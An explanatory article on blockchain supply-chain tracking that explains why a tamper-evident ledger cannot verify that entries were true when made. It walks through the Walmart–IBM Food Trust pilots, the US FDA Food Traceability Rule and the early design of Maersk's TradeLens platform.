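# Blockchain supply-chain tracking and the data-entry problem

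## What a shared ledger can prove about goods, and what it cannot

Blockchain supply-chain tracking uses a shared ledger to record where goods come from and who has held them. Several organisations keep matching copies of the ledger, so none of them can change past entries unnoticed. From about 2016, companies built such ledgers for food, shipping containers, diamonds, minerals and medicines, with mixed results. Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, their platform for container shipping, and IBM stopped selling the software suite that carried Food Trust, its network for tracing food. Tracr, a diamond-tracking platform from the mining company De Beers, is still growing. This history has drawn new interest because people now propose similar tracking for advanced AI chips and for the use of computing power.

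Some of the projects closed for ordinary commercial reasons, but all of them, including the survivors, faced a problem that more customers would not have solved. A ledger can show that nobody has altered a record, but it cannot show whether the record was true when someone entered it or whether the goods still match it.

Without a shared ledger, the companies along a supply chain keep separate databases or rely on a platform that one company runs. *Blockchain in Supply Chain* (Ramachandran, Malik and colleagues, 2021) points out that the operator of such a platform controls the whole record and, in a dispute, may hold back logs that show its own mistake. A farm, a carrier and a supermarket that do not fully trust one another may therefore each prefer to hold a copy of the record.

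### Hashes, signatures and chained blocks

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and it changes if the data change. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives examples from a common hash function, SHA-256. The hash of the single character "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Both are 64 characters long, as the hash of a photograph or a thousand-page contract would be. Nobody can feasibly work out the data from a hash, or find a second document with the same hash. Finding any two inputs that share a hash would require about 2^128 attempts on average. Yaga and colleagues estimate that this would take the whole Bitcoin network, as it stood in 2015, roughly 36 trillion years.

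A digital signature ties a statement to a key. Each participant keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the statement to produce the signature, and anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the statement. If someone changes even a comma in the statement, the check fails.

A blockchain groups signed entries into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before it. Suppose a crate of apples passes from a farm to a carrier to a warehouse, and each of them signs one record. Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so in this example a record's hash is the last three digits of the sum of 31 times the weight in kilograms, 17 times the day of the month, and 7 times the previous record's hash. This rule provides no security, because anyone could find another record with the same hash in a minute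 or two, but it links the records in the same way as a real hash.

| Record | Signer | Statement | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farm | 480 kg, packed on day 3 | 000 | 931 |
| 2 | Carrier | 480 kg, collected on day 4 | 931 | 465 |
| 3 | Warehouse | 480 kg, received on day 6 | 465 | 237 |

The apples arrive warm and bruised, and the carrier wants to make it look as if it held them for one day instead of two. It changes "day 4" to "day 5" in its own copy of record 2 and signs the new version. This changes the fingerprint of record 2 to 482, but record 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 465, so any program that recomputes the chain stops at the mismatch.

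The carrier can also write 482 into record 3, which changes that record's own fingerprint from 237 to 356. The carrier's copy is then consistent from end to end, but the farm and the warehouse hold copies that end in 237. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that, in general, a culprit can change only a local copy, and comparison with the other copies exposes the tampering. This comparison is useful because the copies are independent, and the hash makes it easy because the parties need to compare only one short string instead of the entire history.

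### Networks of known companies

Anyone can join Bitcoin and write to its ledger, but companies tracking goods have mostly preferred a permissioned blockchain, a shared ledger of chained blocks that only approved and identified organisations may run or write to. Yaga and colleagues compare a permissioned blockchain to a corporate intranet and a network like Bitcoin to the public internet. Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used toolkit for building permissioned blockchains, is open-source software that IBM engineers largely wrote and the Linux Foundation hosts. Androulaki, Barger and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperledger Fabric*, counted more than 400 prototypes, trials and working systems that used it, and listed food safety, trade logistics and diamond provenance among the applications.

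In a Fabric network, a membership service gives every participant a cryptographic identity. A carrier that wants to record a pickup sends a signed proposal to computers belonging to several member organisations. Each computer runs the same agreed program on the proposal, against its own copy of the ledger, and signs the result. When the carrier has enough matching signed results to satisfy the network's policy (three out of five, say), it sends them to an ordering service. This service puts incoming entries in sequence, packs them into blocks and links each block to the previous one by hash. Every member's computer then checks the signatures and looks for conflicts with earlier entries before it updates its copy.

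The signing step in Fabric is called "endorsement", which can mislead. The endorsing companies vouch that the program gave the same output on the same input. They may not have seen the crate, and the ordering service processes entries regardless of what they mean.

Members can also set up channels, which are separate ledgers for smaller groups. The Hyperledger Fabric documentation recommends them for networks that include competitors. But a ledger shared by only two firms leaves only two copies to compare.

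### What a valid entry establishes

A valid entry in such a ledger shows that a particular party signed a particular statement, that they signed it no later than the time the network accepted it, and that the statement has not changed since, though each of these conclusions needs some qualification.

"This party signed" really means that someone with the party's private key signed. A thief who copies the key produces genuine signatures.

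A ledger can show that an entry was made no later than a certain time, but the event it describes may have happened long before. A carrier can enter on day 6 that it collected a crate on day 4, and the ledger will show when the entry arrived. The order of entries is more reliable than their clock times because, as Yaga and colleagues note, an attacker might change the clock of a computer in the ordering service.

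A shared ledger can prove that a record has not changed only as long as independent parties hold the copies. Yaga and colleagues object to the popular word "immutable" because the owner or consortium behind a permissioned network can replace any number of blocks, and an administrator with enough access may be able to rewrite history. "Tamper-evident" is the safer term because someone holding an older copy can detect the change.

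For some statements, proof of who signed them is nearly all that anyone wants. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, gives the example of degree certificates from MIT. Anybody can put a fake MIT certificate on a public blockchain, but nobody without MIT's key can sign it as MIT, so an employer can reject the fake at once. This works because MIT is the authority on who holds its degrees. Similarly, signing an agreement to pay or a transfer of legal title largely creates the fact it records. But a farm's signature on a record of a 480-kilogram crate of apples does not make the weight or contents correct, or guarantee that the crate existed.

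### The data-entry problem

A bitcoin exists only as a ledger entry, so no physical object can contradict the entry, whereas a cheese may not match its record. Caldarelli (2022) argues in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* that this is why the reliability of cryptocurrency records does not carry over to goods, since nobody has a secure way to attach a physical thing to a ledger permanently, and people can manipulate the usual substitutes, such as QR codes and holograms. A record's physical binding is whatever ties it to one particular object. It may be a label, a seal, a serial number or a measured feature of the object itself, as when a diamond company matches a stone to an earlier scan.

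The data-entry problem is that a ledger cannot check whether what people write into it is true of the physical world. Writers on blockchains call the general form the oracle problem, an oracle being any person, sensor or service that supplies outside facts to a ledger. With goods it takes four forms:

- *False entry*, a statement that was untrue when someone recorded it: a seller registers a cargo that does not exist.
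- *Substitution*, swapping the goods while keeping the record, label or serial number: a trader empties a sack with an organic label and refills it with ordinary grain.
- *Omission*, goods or events that nobody ever records: a dairy finds that a batch has failed a safety test, sells it anyway and never enters the result.
- *Duplication*, one identity or certificate serving several items: a counterfeiter copies the QR code from one genuine cheese onto five hundred others.

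All of these problems are older than blockchains. Chang, Iakovou and Shi (2019), in *Blockchain in Global Supply Chains and Cross Border Trade*, report sales of non-existent cargo and forged bills of lading, the documents that entitle their holder to collect a shipment. They also note that halal, kosher and organic foods are indistinguishable from the conventional kind, which makes substitution easy.

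Two of their cases show the limits of what a ledger could have done. At the port of Antwerp, drug traffickers hid cocaine and heroin in legitimate cargo and recruited hackers, who had access for more than two years to the systems that controlled the containers. The hackers released containers to the traffickers' own trucks and deleted data, leaving "ghost containers" behind. Independent copies of the port's records could have exposed the deletions but not the drugs, which no sender had declared. The other case is a British supplier of supermarket chicken that, according to a 2017 report in the *Guardian*, tampered with food safety records to get customers to buy expired meat. A shared ledger would expose a date that a worker changed after recording it, but it would preserve a date that was wrong when the worker first entered it.

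Yaga and colleagues note that false entries can also come from broken sensors and honest human mistakes, and that this problem affects digital systems in general. Matt Higginson, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told the trade publication Supply Chain Dive that industry experts put the share of faulty data in supply-chain systems at 35% to 40%. The estimate is loose, but if it is roughly right, a company that copies its existing records onto a tamper-evident blockchain copies many errors too.

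### How far consistency checks go

If a ledger covers a whole supply chain, software can compare its entries with one another, which it cannot do with a drawer of paper certificates. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, works out how much such comparisons can achieve, using the event descriptions of GS1, a standards body for supply-chain data. The proposed system applies five rules. One lot cannot be in two locations at once. Nobody may backdate an event so that it conflicts with the known order of events. A processor's output cannot exceed its recorded input. A company cannot claim an unbroken cold chain if its own log shows the goods warming up. Nobody may rely on a certificate that has expired or that its issuer has revoked. When two signed statements break a rule, anyone who can read the relevant fields can confirm the contradiction from the statements alone.

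More observers make a contradiction more likely to be caught. If each of *h* independent observers has a probability *p* of spotting it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*. Ten observers with a 20% chance each bring it to 89%. The observers must be independent, because ten who run identical checks on identical data all succeed or all fail together. They also need to see the data, and companies have good commercial reasons to hide volumes, prices and routes. Cryptography allows outsiders to verify that some rules were followed without seeing the figures, though Cochinescu concedes that a decline in quality along a chain is hard to check privately.

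The more basic limit is what Cochinescu calls consistent lies. If a party's false statements all agree with one another, there is no contradiction to find, so *p* in the formula is zero and the result is zero however many observers there are.

*Secure Blockchain-Based Supply Chain Management with Verifiable Digital Twins* (Botta, Fusco and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a farm that makes mozzarella from the milk of Italian Mediterranean buffalo. A public blockchain shows the farm's location, its size, the number of buffalo it keeps and the amount of mozzarella that reaches the shops each day. Anyone can check that the farm does not claim more cheese than its herd could plausibly supply. If a virus then strikes the herd and the farm makes up the shortage of buffalo milk with cow's milk, the recorded output is still plausible for a farm of that size, so this check does not detect the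 substitution.

In a hypothetical case, a coffee farm holds a certificate for up to 100 tonnes a year but harvests only 60 in a poor season. It buys 40 uncertified tonnes for cash from a neighbour outside the network, mixes the two lots and records a harvest of 100 tonnes.

| Entry on the ledger | Tonnes on the ledger | Truly certified tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Farm: harvested | 100 | 60 |
| Farm: shipped | 100 | 60 |
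| Exporter: received | 100 | 60 |
| Exporter: sold as certified | 100 | 60 |

Every total on the ledger balances. The exporter was honest, since 100 tonnes did cross its scales and it could not tell certified beans from the neighbour's. The farm made a false entry about its harvest, left out its purchase from the neighbour, and sold the neighbour's coffee under its own certificate, but none of this conflicts with anything else on the ledger.

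The checks are still worth having. If the farm had recorded its true harvest of 60 tonnes and then shipped 100, the quantity rule would have caught it, so the farm has to lie when it first records the harvest. If it had tried to ship 130 tonnes, it would have exceeded the limit on its certificate. The ledger caps the fraud at the gap between the certified volume and the real harvest. That gap is widest in a bad year, when a farm also has the most reason to cheat. Detecting the extra 40 tonnes takes evidence from outside the ledger, such as a count of the trees, the neighbour's accounts or a visit during the harvest.

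### Sensors and inspectors

One response to the data-entry problem is to take data entry out of the seller's hands. Botta and colleagues propose a scanner that, after training on a category of goods, can tell whether a sample belongs to it, for instance whether a mozzarella comes from buffalo or cow's milk. Inspectors record the result on the ledger. The proof that this system is secure explicitly assumes that a registration authority gives the right credentials to the right parties, that the company issuing the scanners supplies only devices that work correctly, and that producers and manufacturers are honest when they define a category and its physical benchmark. The first two assumptions can be relaxed, for example by dividing the registration authority's work among several bodies so that no single one can corrupt the system. But buyers who used to rely on the farmer's word must still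 trust whoever makes the scanners.

Simpler sensors have the same property. A sound thermometer measures the temperature only where it sits, and a driver can put it in the coldest corner of the trailer. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) proposes that a group of robots take readings and agree on one, because relying on a single data supplier brings trust and central control back into a system meant to do without them. Using more suppliers has its own weaknesses. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) describes how suppliers can settle into giving standard answers without validating any data, and how some simply copy what others report, so five matching reports may be no better evidence than one. Anomaly-detection software can filter out odd readings, but not false entries made to look normal. Caldarelli's 2025 paper concludes that even AI filters depend on inputs they cannot verify.

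Human inspectors can add credibility to the data on a shared ledger. Caldarelli's 2022 paper follows a dairy cooperative in northern Italy that turned to blockchain in 2018 because counterfeiters were copying its cheese. The dairy controlled its own product data, so its word alone would have proved little. The project therefore registered only products that an outside body had already certified under Italy's protected-origin scheme, which Caldarelli describes as redirecting trust to an actor with undisputed credibility. An IT consultant double-checks and uploads the data. Caldarelli acknowledges that the dairy, the consultant or the certifier could each still supply false information.

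Certification may still be a large improvement, because a certifier with a long reputation and no share in the sale is a more reliable source than the seller, although less so if the seller pays its fees. But buyers would get most of that benefit from a certificate on an ordinary website, since it comes from the certifier rather than the ledger. An inspection also covers only what the certifier saw that day. Keeping the right label on the right cheese after the inspector leaves is a problem of physical binding.

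### Lasting evidence and blame

Defenders of these systems fairly reply that a false statement is useful evidence later if its author has signed it and cannot withdraw it. Nigel Gopie, then marketing leader for IBM Blockchain, told Supply Chain Dive that the ledger creates a digital trail "leading back to each participant's door", and that when a company corrects an entry, the earlier version stays visible. Yaga and colleagues write that members of a permissioned network know who the others are and where they are incorporated, so an injured party knows whom to sue and in which courts. Dahmani, Li and Sharma (2026) accept in *A Blockchain-as-a-Service Solution for TAFES-Compliant Verification of Fair Trade Certifications* that a blockchain does not guarantee accurate inputs, but they still count this kind of traceability to authorised actors as a requirement for audits and enforcement.

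The reply is strong in the coffee case. Suppose an auditor learns two years later that the harvest was 60 tonnes. The farm cannot produce a revised record or deny claiming 100, and the exporter can show which statement it relied on. With paper files or a database the farm controlled, they might have argued for years about who wrote what and when. Knowing that they can be held to their original claims may also keep some farms honest.

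A ledger cannot always settle blame by itself. Cochinescu's system imposes an automatic penalty only when one party's own statements plainly show the fault, as when a company records the same lot in two places at once. If a sender records 100 crates and the receiver records 90, the records conflict but don't show who is at fault. A thief may have taken ten crates on the road, or either party may be lying. Cochinescu leaves such cases to people outside the system, because a rule that always blamed the later statement would punish honest receivers. A stolen key is a worse problem, because the evidence then strongly implicates the key's owner, who is the victim.

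Deterrence depends on the odds of discovery. In Cochinescu's scheme, each participant puts up a deposit and loses it if it is clearly responsible for a contradiction. Fraud with physical goods often pays out before anyone notices, so we can assume the liar keeps the gain *g* even if caught. With a probability of detection *p* and a deposit *S*, lying is worth *g* − *pS* on average, so the deposit deters only if *S* is greater than *g*/*p*. If the 40 extra tonnes earn the coffee farm €20,000 and it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the deposit must exceed €200,000, which few farms could raise. Because the farm's entries never contradict one another, the ledger's own checks can't catch the lie, and any chance of detection has to come from auditors, laboratory tests, informers or luck.

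## Food: the Walmart pilots and IBM Food Trust

In October 2016 Walmart and IBM announced two trials of a shared ledger for food. One traced sliced mangoes sold in Walmart's US stores, and the other traced pork sold in its stores in China. Both ran on Hyperledger Fabric.

Walmart's main worry was food poisoning. Hackett (2016) reports in *Walmart and IBM Are Partnering to Put Chinese Pork on a Blockchain* that spinach carrying *E. coli* had killed three people and sickened more than 200 across 26 US states ten years earlier. Kamath (2018) writes in *Food Traceability on Blockchain* that health officials took almost two weeks to trace the spinach to one supplier, one day's production and one lot, and that Americans stopped eating spinach altogether in the meantime. Firms in a food supply chain typically know only whom they bought from and whom they sold to, so investigators must work through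 the paperwork one firm at a time.

### Seven days against 2.2 seconds

To set a baseline, Frank Yiannas, then Walmart's vice president of food safety, bought a packet of sliced mangoes at a nearby Walmart and asked staff to find out as fast as possible which farm they came from. The staff phoned and emailed distributors and suppliers and had an answer almost seven days later, according to *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain*, a case study from LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation body that hosts Fabric. Walmart's *Blockchain in the food supply chain* gives the time as 6 days, 18 hours and 26 minutes. It also mentions that all the data was already "in the system", so staff spent the week finding and joining up existing records.

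Walmart and IBM then built the ledger. Walmart's engineers chose the data fields with GS1, the standards body, and IBM wrote the programs that run on the ledger. Suppliers put new labels on their goods and uploaded the data themselves through a web page. Kamath lists the required fields as lot number, pack date, quantity shipped, unit of measure, purchase order number and shipment identifiers. Harvest date and pallet number were optional. According to *Walmart*, a Harvard student essay, an employee traced a shipment by typing a six-digit lot number into a web portal. For the mangoes, the trace took 2.2 seconds.

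This became the most famous number in blockchain supply-chain tracking, and Yiannas recommended it to other companies as a model soundbite. But the two times are for different work, and the comparison omits a third arrangement.

| | Original trace | Trace on the ledger | Same uploads in an ordinary database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records when the clock starts | Scattered among several firms | Already uploaded in agreed fields | Already uploaded in agreed fields |
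| What the clock measures | Phone calls and emails | One lookup | One lookup |
| Time | 6 days 18 h 26 min | 2.2 seconds | None reported |

An ordinary database can find one record among millions in well under a second, so one holding the same records would very probably have matched or beaten the ledger's 2.2 seconds. The pilot shows that collecting records in a common format before anyone needs them is useful, but not that a blockchain is a better place to keep them. The 2.2 seconds also exclude the time suppliers spent on labelling and uploading.

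Other trials suggest that most of the improvement in tracing comes from the common format. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT) to run mock investigations with tomatoes, chicken, peanuts and crushed red pepper. Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) reports that many of the platforms companies already used could easily support some tracing, and that the difficulties came from gaps in communication and the lack of a common vocabulary and a standard for records. In 2020 six industry organisations ran practice traces of leafy greens, and IFT (2020) reported that a standard template for exchanging product information was enough to speed up the tracing.

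Yiannas argued for the blockchain on different grounds, saying that Walmart's earlier traceability systems had never scaled because they were centralised databases. Brigid McDermott, who ran IBM's food business, made the case at more length in IBM's *Reimagining the Global Food Supply Through Blockchain*. Each retailer used its own system for fear that competitors would see its data, so suppliers had to enter the same facts differently for each customer. IBM's ledger lets the owners of data decide who may see it, and McDermott expected this to persuade even competitors to share one system.

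That may be right, although a database run by a neutral body with the same access rules might have reassured them too. Either way, the claim is about how many firms will join, which a speed test can't measure. The evidence had to come from what suppliers did over the next few years.

The early accounts of the pilots should also be read with some caution. Kamath's is the fullest, but it draws on interviews with Yiannas and McDermott, and IBM is a paying member of the institute that funded it. Kamath, Walmart and the Linux Foundation all report how fast the trace was, but none of them reports how often a trace led to the wrong farm.

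### Certificates for pork

The pork trial's task was harder because Walmart wanted it to deter fraud as well as speed up tracing. Someone selling mislabelled pork has a reason to lie about where it came from, while a distributor who handled contaminated spinach usually did not. Walmart knew this from experience, because a Chinese city had closed 13 of its stores in 2011 over mislabelled pork, according to Kamath's references.

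Walmart ran the trial with IBM and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Hackett reported that the ledger would hold farm origins, factory data, expiry dates, storage temperatures and shipping details, and wrote that fraud and inaccuracies are "much harder to get away with" on it. According to Kamath, every pig had a bar-coded tag, radio tags and cameras tracked its movements, more cameras filmed the slaughterhouse, and trucks carried temperature and humidity sensors. Sellers could gather the data in an electronic certificate and link it to the packet with a QR code.

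LF Decentralized Trust reports that the pork system allowed people to upload certificates of authenticity, "bringing more trust" to the trade. How much a buyer should trust a certificate depends on who uploads it. If an inspection body signs the certificate with its own key, a buyer can rule out a forgery, just as an employer can with a signed degree. If a slaughterhouse uploads a scan of a paper certificate, the signature shows only that the slaughterhouse uploaded the file by a certain date, and the blockchain would preserve a forged scan as permanently as a real one. The published accounts of the pilot do not make clear which of these Walmart had in mind.

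Even a genuine certificate has to stay with the right meat. A live pig can carry a tag, but its cuts need new labels, which somebody prints at the cutting plant. After that, the only physical link between the meat and its certificate is a sticker on a plastic tray, so someone could swap the meat or copy the sticker.

Kamath cites the European horsemeat fraud of 2013 as a reason for better tracing. Sellers had replaced beef and lamb with horse in more than 4.5 million products. But detecting the substitution takes a laboratory test of the meat, because sellers who were willing to write "beef" on their paperwork would presumably have written it on a blockchain ledger too.

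### Sensors and "immutable garbage"

Another project, run by the Australian company BeefLedger, tracked beef exported to China and tried to connect sensors to a ledger. Its leaders wrote one of the more candid papers on what went wrong with the idea. When the project launched, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2018) quoted the head of a partner organisation as saying that blockchain would create an "unbreakable, immutable record" from paddock to plate. The plans included new packaging to stop fake products being substituted, and apps that would let customers check where their meat came from.

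Three years later BeefLedger's chair, Warwick Powell, was the first author of a much more cautious assessment, *Garbage In Garbage Out* (Powell, Foth and colleagues, 2021). He and his colleagues drew on their observations from the export project, which combined a blockchain with internet-connected sensors to record events along the supply chain. They concluded that the blockchain did nothing to fix the usual faults in sensor data, and that what it stored "may simply be immutable garbage". This conclusion is more credible because it went against Powell's commercial interest.

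The proposed remedy is to use the ledger to establish common knowledge rather than absolute truth. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a container's sensor shows the beef at 3°C. The packer, carrier and buyer might all receive the reading at once, having agreed beforehand that it will determine the payment unless one of them objects within a day. The reading could still be wrong, but each party knows what the others have seen, and anyone who would lose money from a bad reading has a reason to challenge it.

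Powell and colleagues combine this with mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to behave as the designer wants. They want to use sensor data to encourage good handling of the next shipment, as well as to document what has already happened.

This is a sensible way to handle disputes between firms whose interests conflict. It gives much less protection when everyone who sees the reading gains from the same lie, or when the victim is a diner in Shanghai who has no part in the agreement. Powell and colleagues present the work as a theoretical argument based on one export trade, so it does not measure how many bad records the remedy would prevent. A companion study by Cao, Powell and colleagues, *Strengthening consumer trust in beef supply chain traceability*, built a prototype that reconciles human and machine records and tested it with Chinese consumers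 in exploratory, qualitative research. Such research can show whether shoppers trust a record more, but not whether the record is true.

### From pilot to order

Walmart expanded its blockchain tracking quickly after the pilots. In August 2017 nine other companies joined Walmart and IBM, including Nestlé, Unilever, Tyson, Dole and the rival grocer Kroger. Fortune (2017) reported hopes that investigations would take seconds instead of weeks. By September 2018 Walmart could trace more than 25 products from five suppliers, including packaged salads and baby food, and IBM counted more than 2 million food products on the network. IBM launched the network commercially as IBM Food Trust in October, according to Food Safety Magazine's *IBM Launches Blockchain Food Traceability Platform* (2018). Members could trace products, share documents such as audit reports with partners of their choice, and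 show shoppers where an item came from.

Walmart then made membership a condition of business for one group of suppliers. In spring 2018, an *E. coli* outbreak in romaine lettuce from Yuma, Arizona, had sickened about 150 people. *Walmart Has a New Way to Track E. Coli Contaminated Foods* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that in September 2018 Walmart told its direct suppliers of leafy greens to join Food Trust by 31 January 2019, and gave those suppliers' own suppliers until September 2019. They had to send a product number, lot codes, purchase orders, and the dates and times of harvesting, processing, shipping and receiving. Workers logged the produce at the farm on handheld devices. Food Safety Magazine noted at the time that these requirements were in addition to the safety certification Walmart already required.

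About three dozen leafy-greens suppliers had to comply. In July 2019, Walmart extended the order to around 40 suppliers of green bell peppers and gave them a year to comply, Food Quality & Safety reported. Walmart's stores in China, where the pork pilot had taken place, instead used technology from a different blockchain company, VeChain, for a tracing platform they launched in 2019 with 23 product lines.

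Walmart's order makes it hard to judge McDermott's claim that a blockchain would win over reluctant firms. TechTarget said Walmart was essentially forcing adoption on suppliers who wanted its business, and quoted an analyst who thought other technologies could solve the same tracking problem. A lettuce grower who joins because Walmart requires it may have no opinion about blockchains, and would have had to enter data into a Walmart database just as promptly.

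### Slow uptake

The system grew slowly even though Walmart had ordered suppliers to join. Walmart had added only one item to its produce-tracking platform in four years, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Puts Pricey Blockchain Food Tracking Platform On Ice*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report. Global Trade Magazine identifies the item as green bell peppers. The count probably covers only produce whose suppliers Walmart required to join, since the company was already tracing more than 25 products in 2018.

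The phrase "on ice" in the PYMNTS headline is an overstatement, since the article itself describes the system as still tracing produce within seconds. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, likewise listed Walmart's system among projects that "still carry on", though more slowly than expected.

Cost and preparation explain much of the delay. In *Smart, Transparent Food Sourcing with Blockchain* (2022), Walmart managers Bhatt and Sristy wrote that suppliers ranged from multinationals to "small mom-and-pop farms", and that some could not use the blockchain because they had no digital records. Other firms, including Walmart, kept their data in several systems that did not match. According to PYMNTS, many small and medium-sized suppliers struggled to get started, and their staff often needed training.

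McDermott warned in 2018 that nobody would join without a positive return. The return for Walmart was fairly clear. A small farm had to do the labelling and data entry every day, but it benefited mostly during an outbreak, when a fast trace might clear its crop and let it keep selling. Spinach growers with no connection to the 2006 outbreak would have paid a lot for that benefit, but it's hard to weigh against a weekly bill. Wladawsky-Berger adds that companies rarely replace a solution that is good enough until the new one has proved its value.

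None of this involved anyone deliberately entering false data, but the managers were aware of that problem too. In a CIOReview article (2022), Bhatt and Sristy wrote that blockchain "relies on each supply chain actor providing accurate information" and encouraged suppliers to use sensors to reduce human error. They also hoped to have software automatically reject a shipment if the supplier's safety certificate had expired.

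### What a real outbreak requires

A real recall would have tested the system better than tracing a packet of mangoes, but the accounts from Walmart, IBM and the Linux Foundation do not describe one in which investigators used it. After the leafy-greens launch, Bhatt and Sristy still wrote that blockchain could "eventually" prevent large recalls or limit their effects. The 2.2-second trace is therefore a test result, not evidence that the system prevented illnesses.

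An actual investigation is also harder than the mango test, because Yiannas started with the packet in hand. People who fall ill have usually thrown the packet away, and they may not remember what they ate. A fast lookup can't help until investigators know which food to trace. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 50 outbreaks that the FDA has investigated since 2024. In at least ten of them, covering at least 300 patients, investigators never identified the food.

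Once investigators have a suspect food, they look for a supplier shared by the places where patients ate or bought food. In an FDA example cited by the Congressional Research Service, patients ate at two restaurants or bought from one grocery store. Fifteen growers, packers and distributors supplied those three businesses, but only one grower supplied all three. Even if the grocery store were a Walmart with perfect records, investigators would need the restaurants' records to find that grower, which is the argument for requiring everyone by law to keep records.

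### The US Food Traceability Rule

Congress called for such a requirement in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, and the FDA published the final Food Traceability Rule in November 2022. The rule covers foods that the FDA considers high-risk, including leafy greens, melons, tomatoes, some cheeses, shell eggs, nut butters and much seafood. The FDA estimated that it would apply to more than 323,000 US businesses. Many of the smallest businesses are exempt, including an estimated 63% of produce farms, which account for about 1% of covered produce sales.

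The rule requires whoever first packs a listed food to give it a traceability lot code, which stays with the food until a firm processes or repackages it. That firm then assigns a new code and records how it connects to the old one. Firms must also record specified details, such as dates, locations and suppliers, at harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt on land of fish from a boat, shipping, receiving, and processing. They must keep a written plan of how they do this. If the FDA asks for the information during an outbreak, they have 24 hours, or another reasonable time the FDA accepts, to supply it, normally as a sortable electronic spreadsheet.

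The rule does not require a blockchain. Congress told the FDA not to prescribe any specific recordkeeping technology, and firms may keep their everyday records on paper. If the spreadsheet is accurate, producing it within a day achieves most of the reduction from almost seven days to 2.2 seconds.

That proviso has caused much of the trouble. The FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025), which proposed delaying the rule, reported that very few companies expected to be ready by the original date of 20 January 2026. Even those that had worked hard to prepare were worried because they relied on accurate data from partners who might be less prepared. Distributors were struggling to get lot codes from their suppliers. The FDA noted that even if every other firm does its part, one firm's failure to pass on the information keeps it from reaching the shop,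 where investigations generally begin. In a public update (FDA, 2025), the agency repeated the point about partners' data and concluded that all the firms covered would have to comply before the rule could deliver its full benefits.

The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that supports the FDA's work, heard the same from industry in more detail. A record of where a firm assigned the lot code can take an investigator straight from the shop to the packer, but this information was often missing or badly defined. Firms do not typically print it on shipping cases, files from trial programmes included it inconsistently, and suppliers kept misunderstanding what they had to provide. A blockchain would have preserved these omissions and honest errors.

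The FDA proposed a new compliance date of 20 July 2028. In November 2025, Congress barred the agency from spending its appropriated funds to administer or enforce the rule before then. By the FDA's central estimate, at a 7% discount rate, the delay saves businesses the equivalent of $73 million a year but forgoes benefits worth $112 million, though the ranges around both figures are very wide. The agency has not finished its own system for receiving and analysing the data, and now expects it to be ready by July 2028.

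### IBM stops selling the suite

IBM had been counting on the original deadline to bring in customers. Food Logistics' *IBM, iFoodDS Launch New Solution to Address FSMA 204 Food Traceability Rule* describes a joint product with iFoodDS, a food-software company whose board Yiannas had joined. The product used IBM's Supply Chain Intelligence Suite to connect companies to the Food Trust network. In September 2024 IBM was selling Food Trust as part of that suite and urging visitors to its web page to prepare for January 2026.

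In March 2025 the FDA announced that it intended to postpone the deadline. On 14 May 2025 IBM withdrew the suite from sale. The FDA's announcement may have influenced that decision, since it removed customers' most urgent reason to buy, but IBM gives no reason on the suite's lifecycle page.

Some companies may still be using the suite, even though IBM has withdrawn it from sale. The lifecycle page, which IBM last updated in February 2026, lists no end-of-support date. Under IBM's general policy for such services, support continues until a customer's contract ends or IBM withdraws the service itself. The page does not mention Food Trust by name or show whether the network is still running.

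## Container shipping: TradeLens

Maersk, then the world's largest container line, developed the TradeLens shipping platform with IBM. The platform needed rival carriers, ports, customs offices and freight forwarders to take part, but Maersk could not make them join, unlike Walmart, which could order its lettuce growers to join a shared ledger. The two companies put TradeLens on sale in December 2018 and announced its closure less than four years later. By then it had processed records for about 70 million containers, and it depended on the people who packed them to declare what was inside.

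### The paperwork

One shipment of avocados from Mombasa to Rotterdam involved 30 organisations, more than 100 people and 200 exchanges of information, according to an overview presentation from TradeLens (2019). Each firm recorded its part of the journey in its own system and passed on some of that information by phone, email or older electronic messages. A forwarder, which arranges transport for cargo owners, might need up to five calls to locate a container. In its letter announcing the product, IBM (2018) listed invoices, packing lists, import declarations and certificates of origin among the documents. Companies often sent these as email attachments or as paper originals by air courier.

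The most important document is the bill of lading, which the carrier issues. It serves as a receipt for the goods, a record of the agreed terms and a document of title, according to FreshPlaza's *DCSA's member carriers commit to a fully standardised electronic bill of lading*. Because it is a document of title, whoever holds the original can claim the cargo or pledge it to a bank. This makes the bill awkward to digitise, since there must be exactly one original and an ordinary computer file is easy to copy. Carriers issue about 45 million bills a year, and in 2021 only 1.2% of them were electronic.

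Small mistakes on paper documents can also delay shipments. The most detailed account of TradeLens, *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022), includes an example from a project leader at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev. The project leader said that some customs authorities accept stamps on documents only in black ink. If the brewer's staff use blue by mistake, the authorities seize the container, and it sits in the port at $150 a day while a new bill of lading travels by post. The project leader said the correction would take minutes on a platform that everyone trusted.

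### How the platform worked

Jovanovic and colleagues conducted 24 interviews between February 2018 and September 2021, many of them with managers at Maersk, IBM and companies that were already joining. Their paper came out while TradeLens was still running. It is therefore a better guide to how the platform worked than to why other companies stayed away.

TradeLens ran on Hyperledger Fabric, the toolkit for permissioned blockchains that Walmart also used. Large companies could connect their own computers to the platform, and small companies could use a web page. Each participating carrier had its own channel, or separate ledger. Records about a Maersk container went only to the computers on Maersk's channel, so a rival such as MSC could not use the platform to study Maersk's customers.

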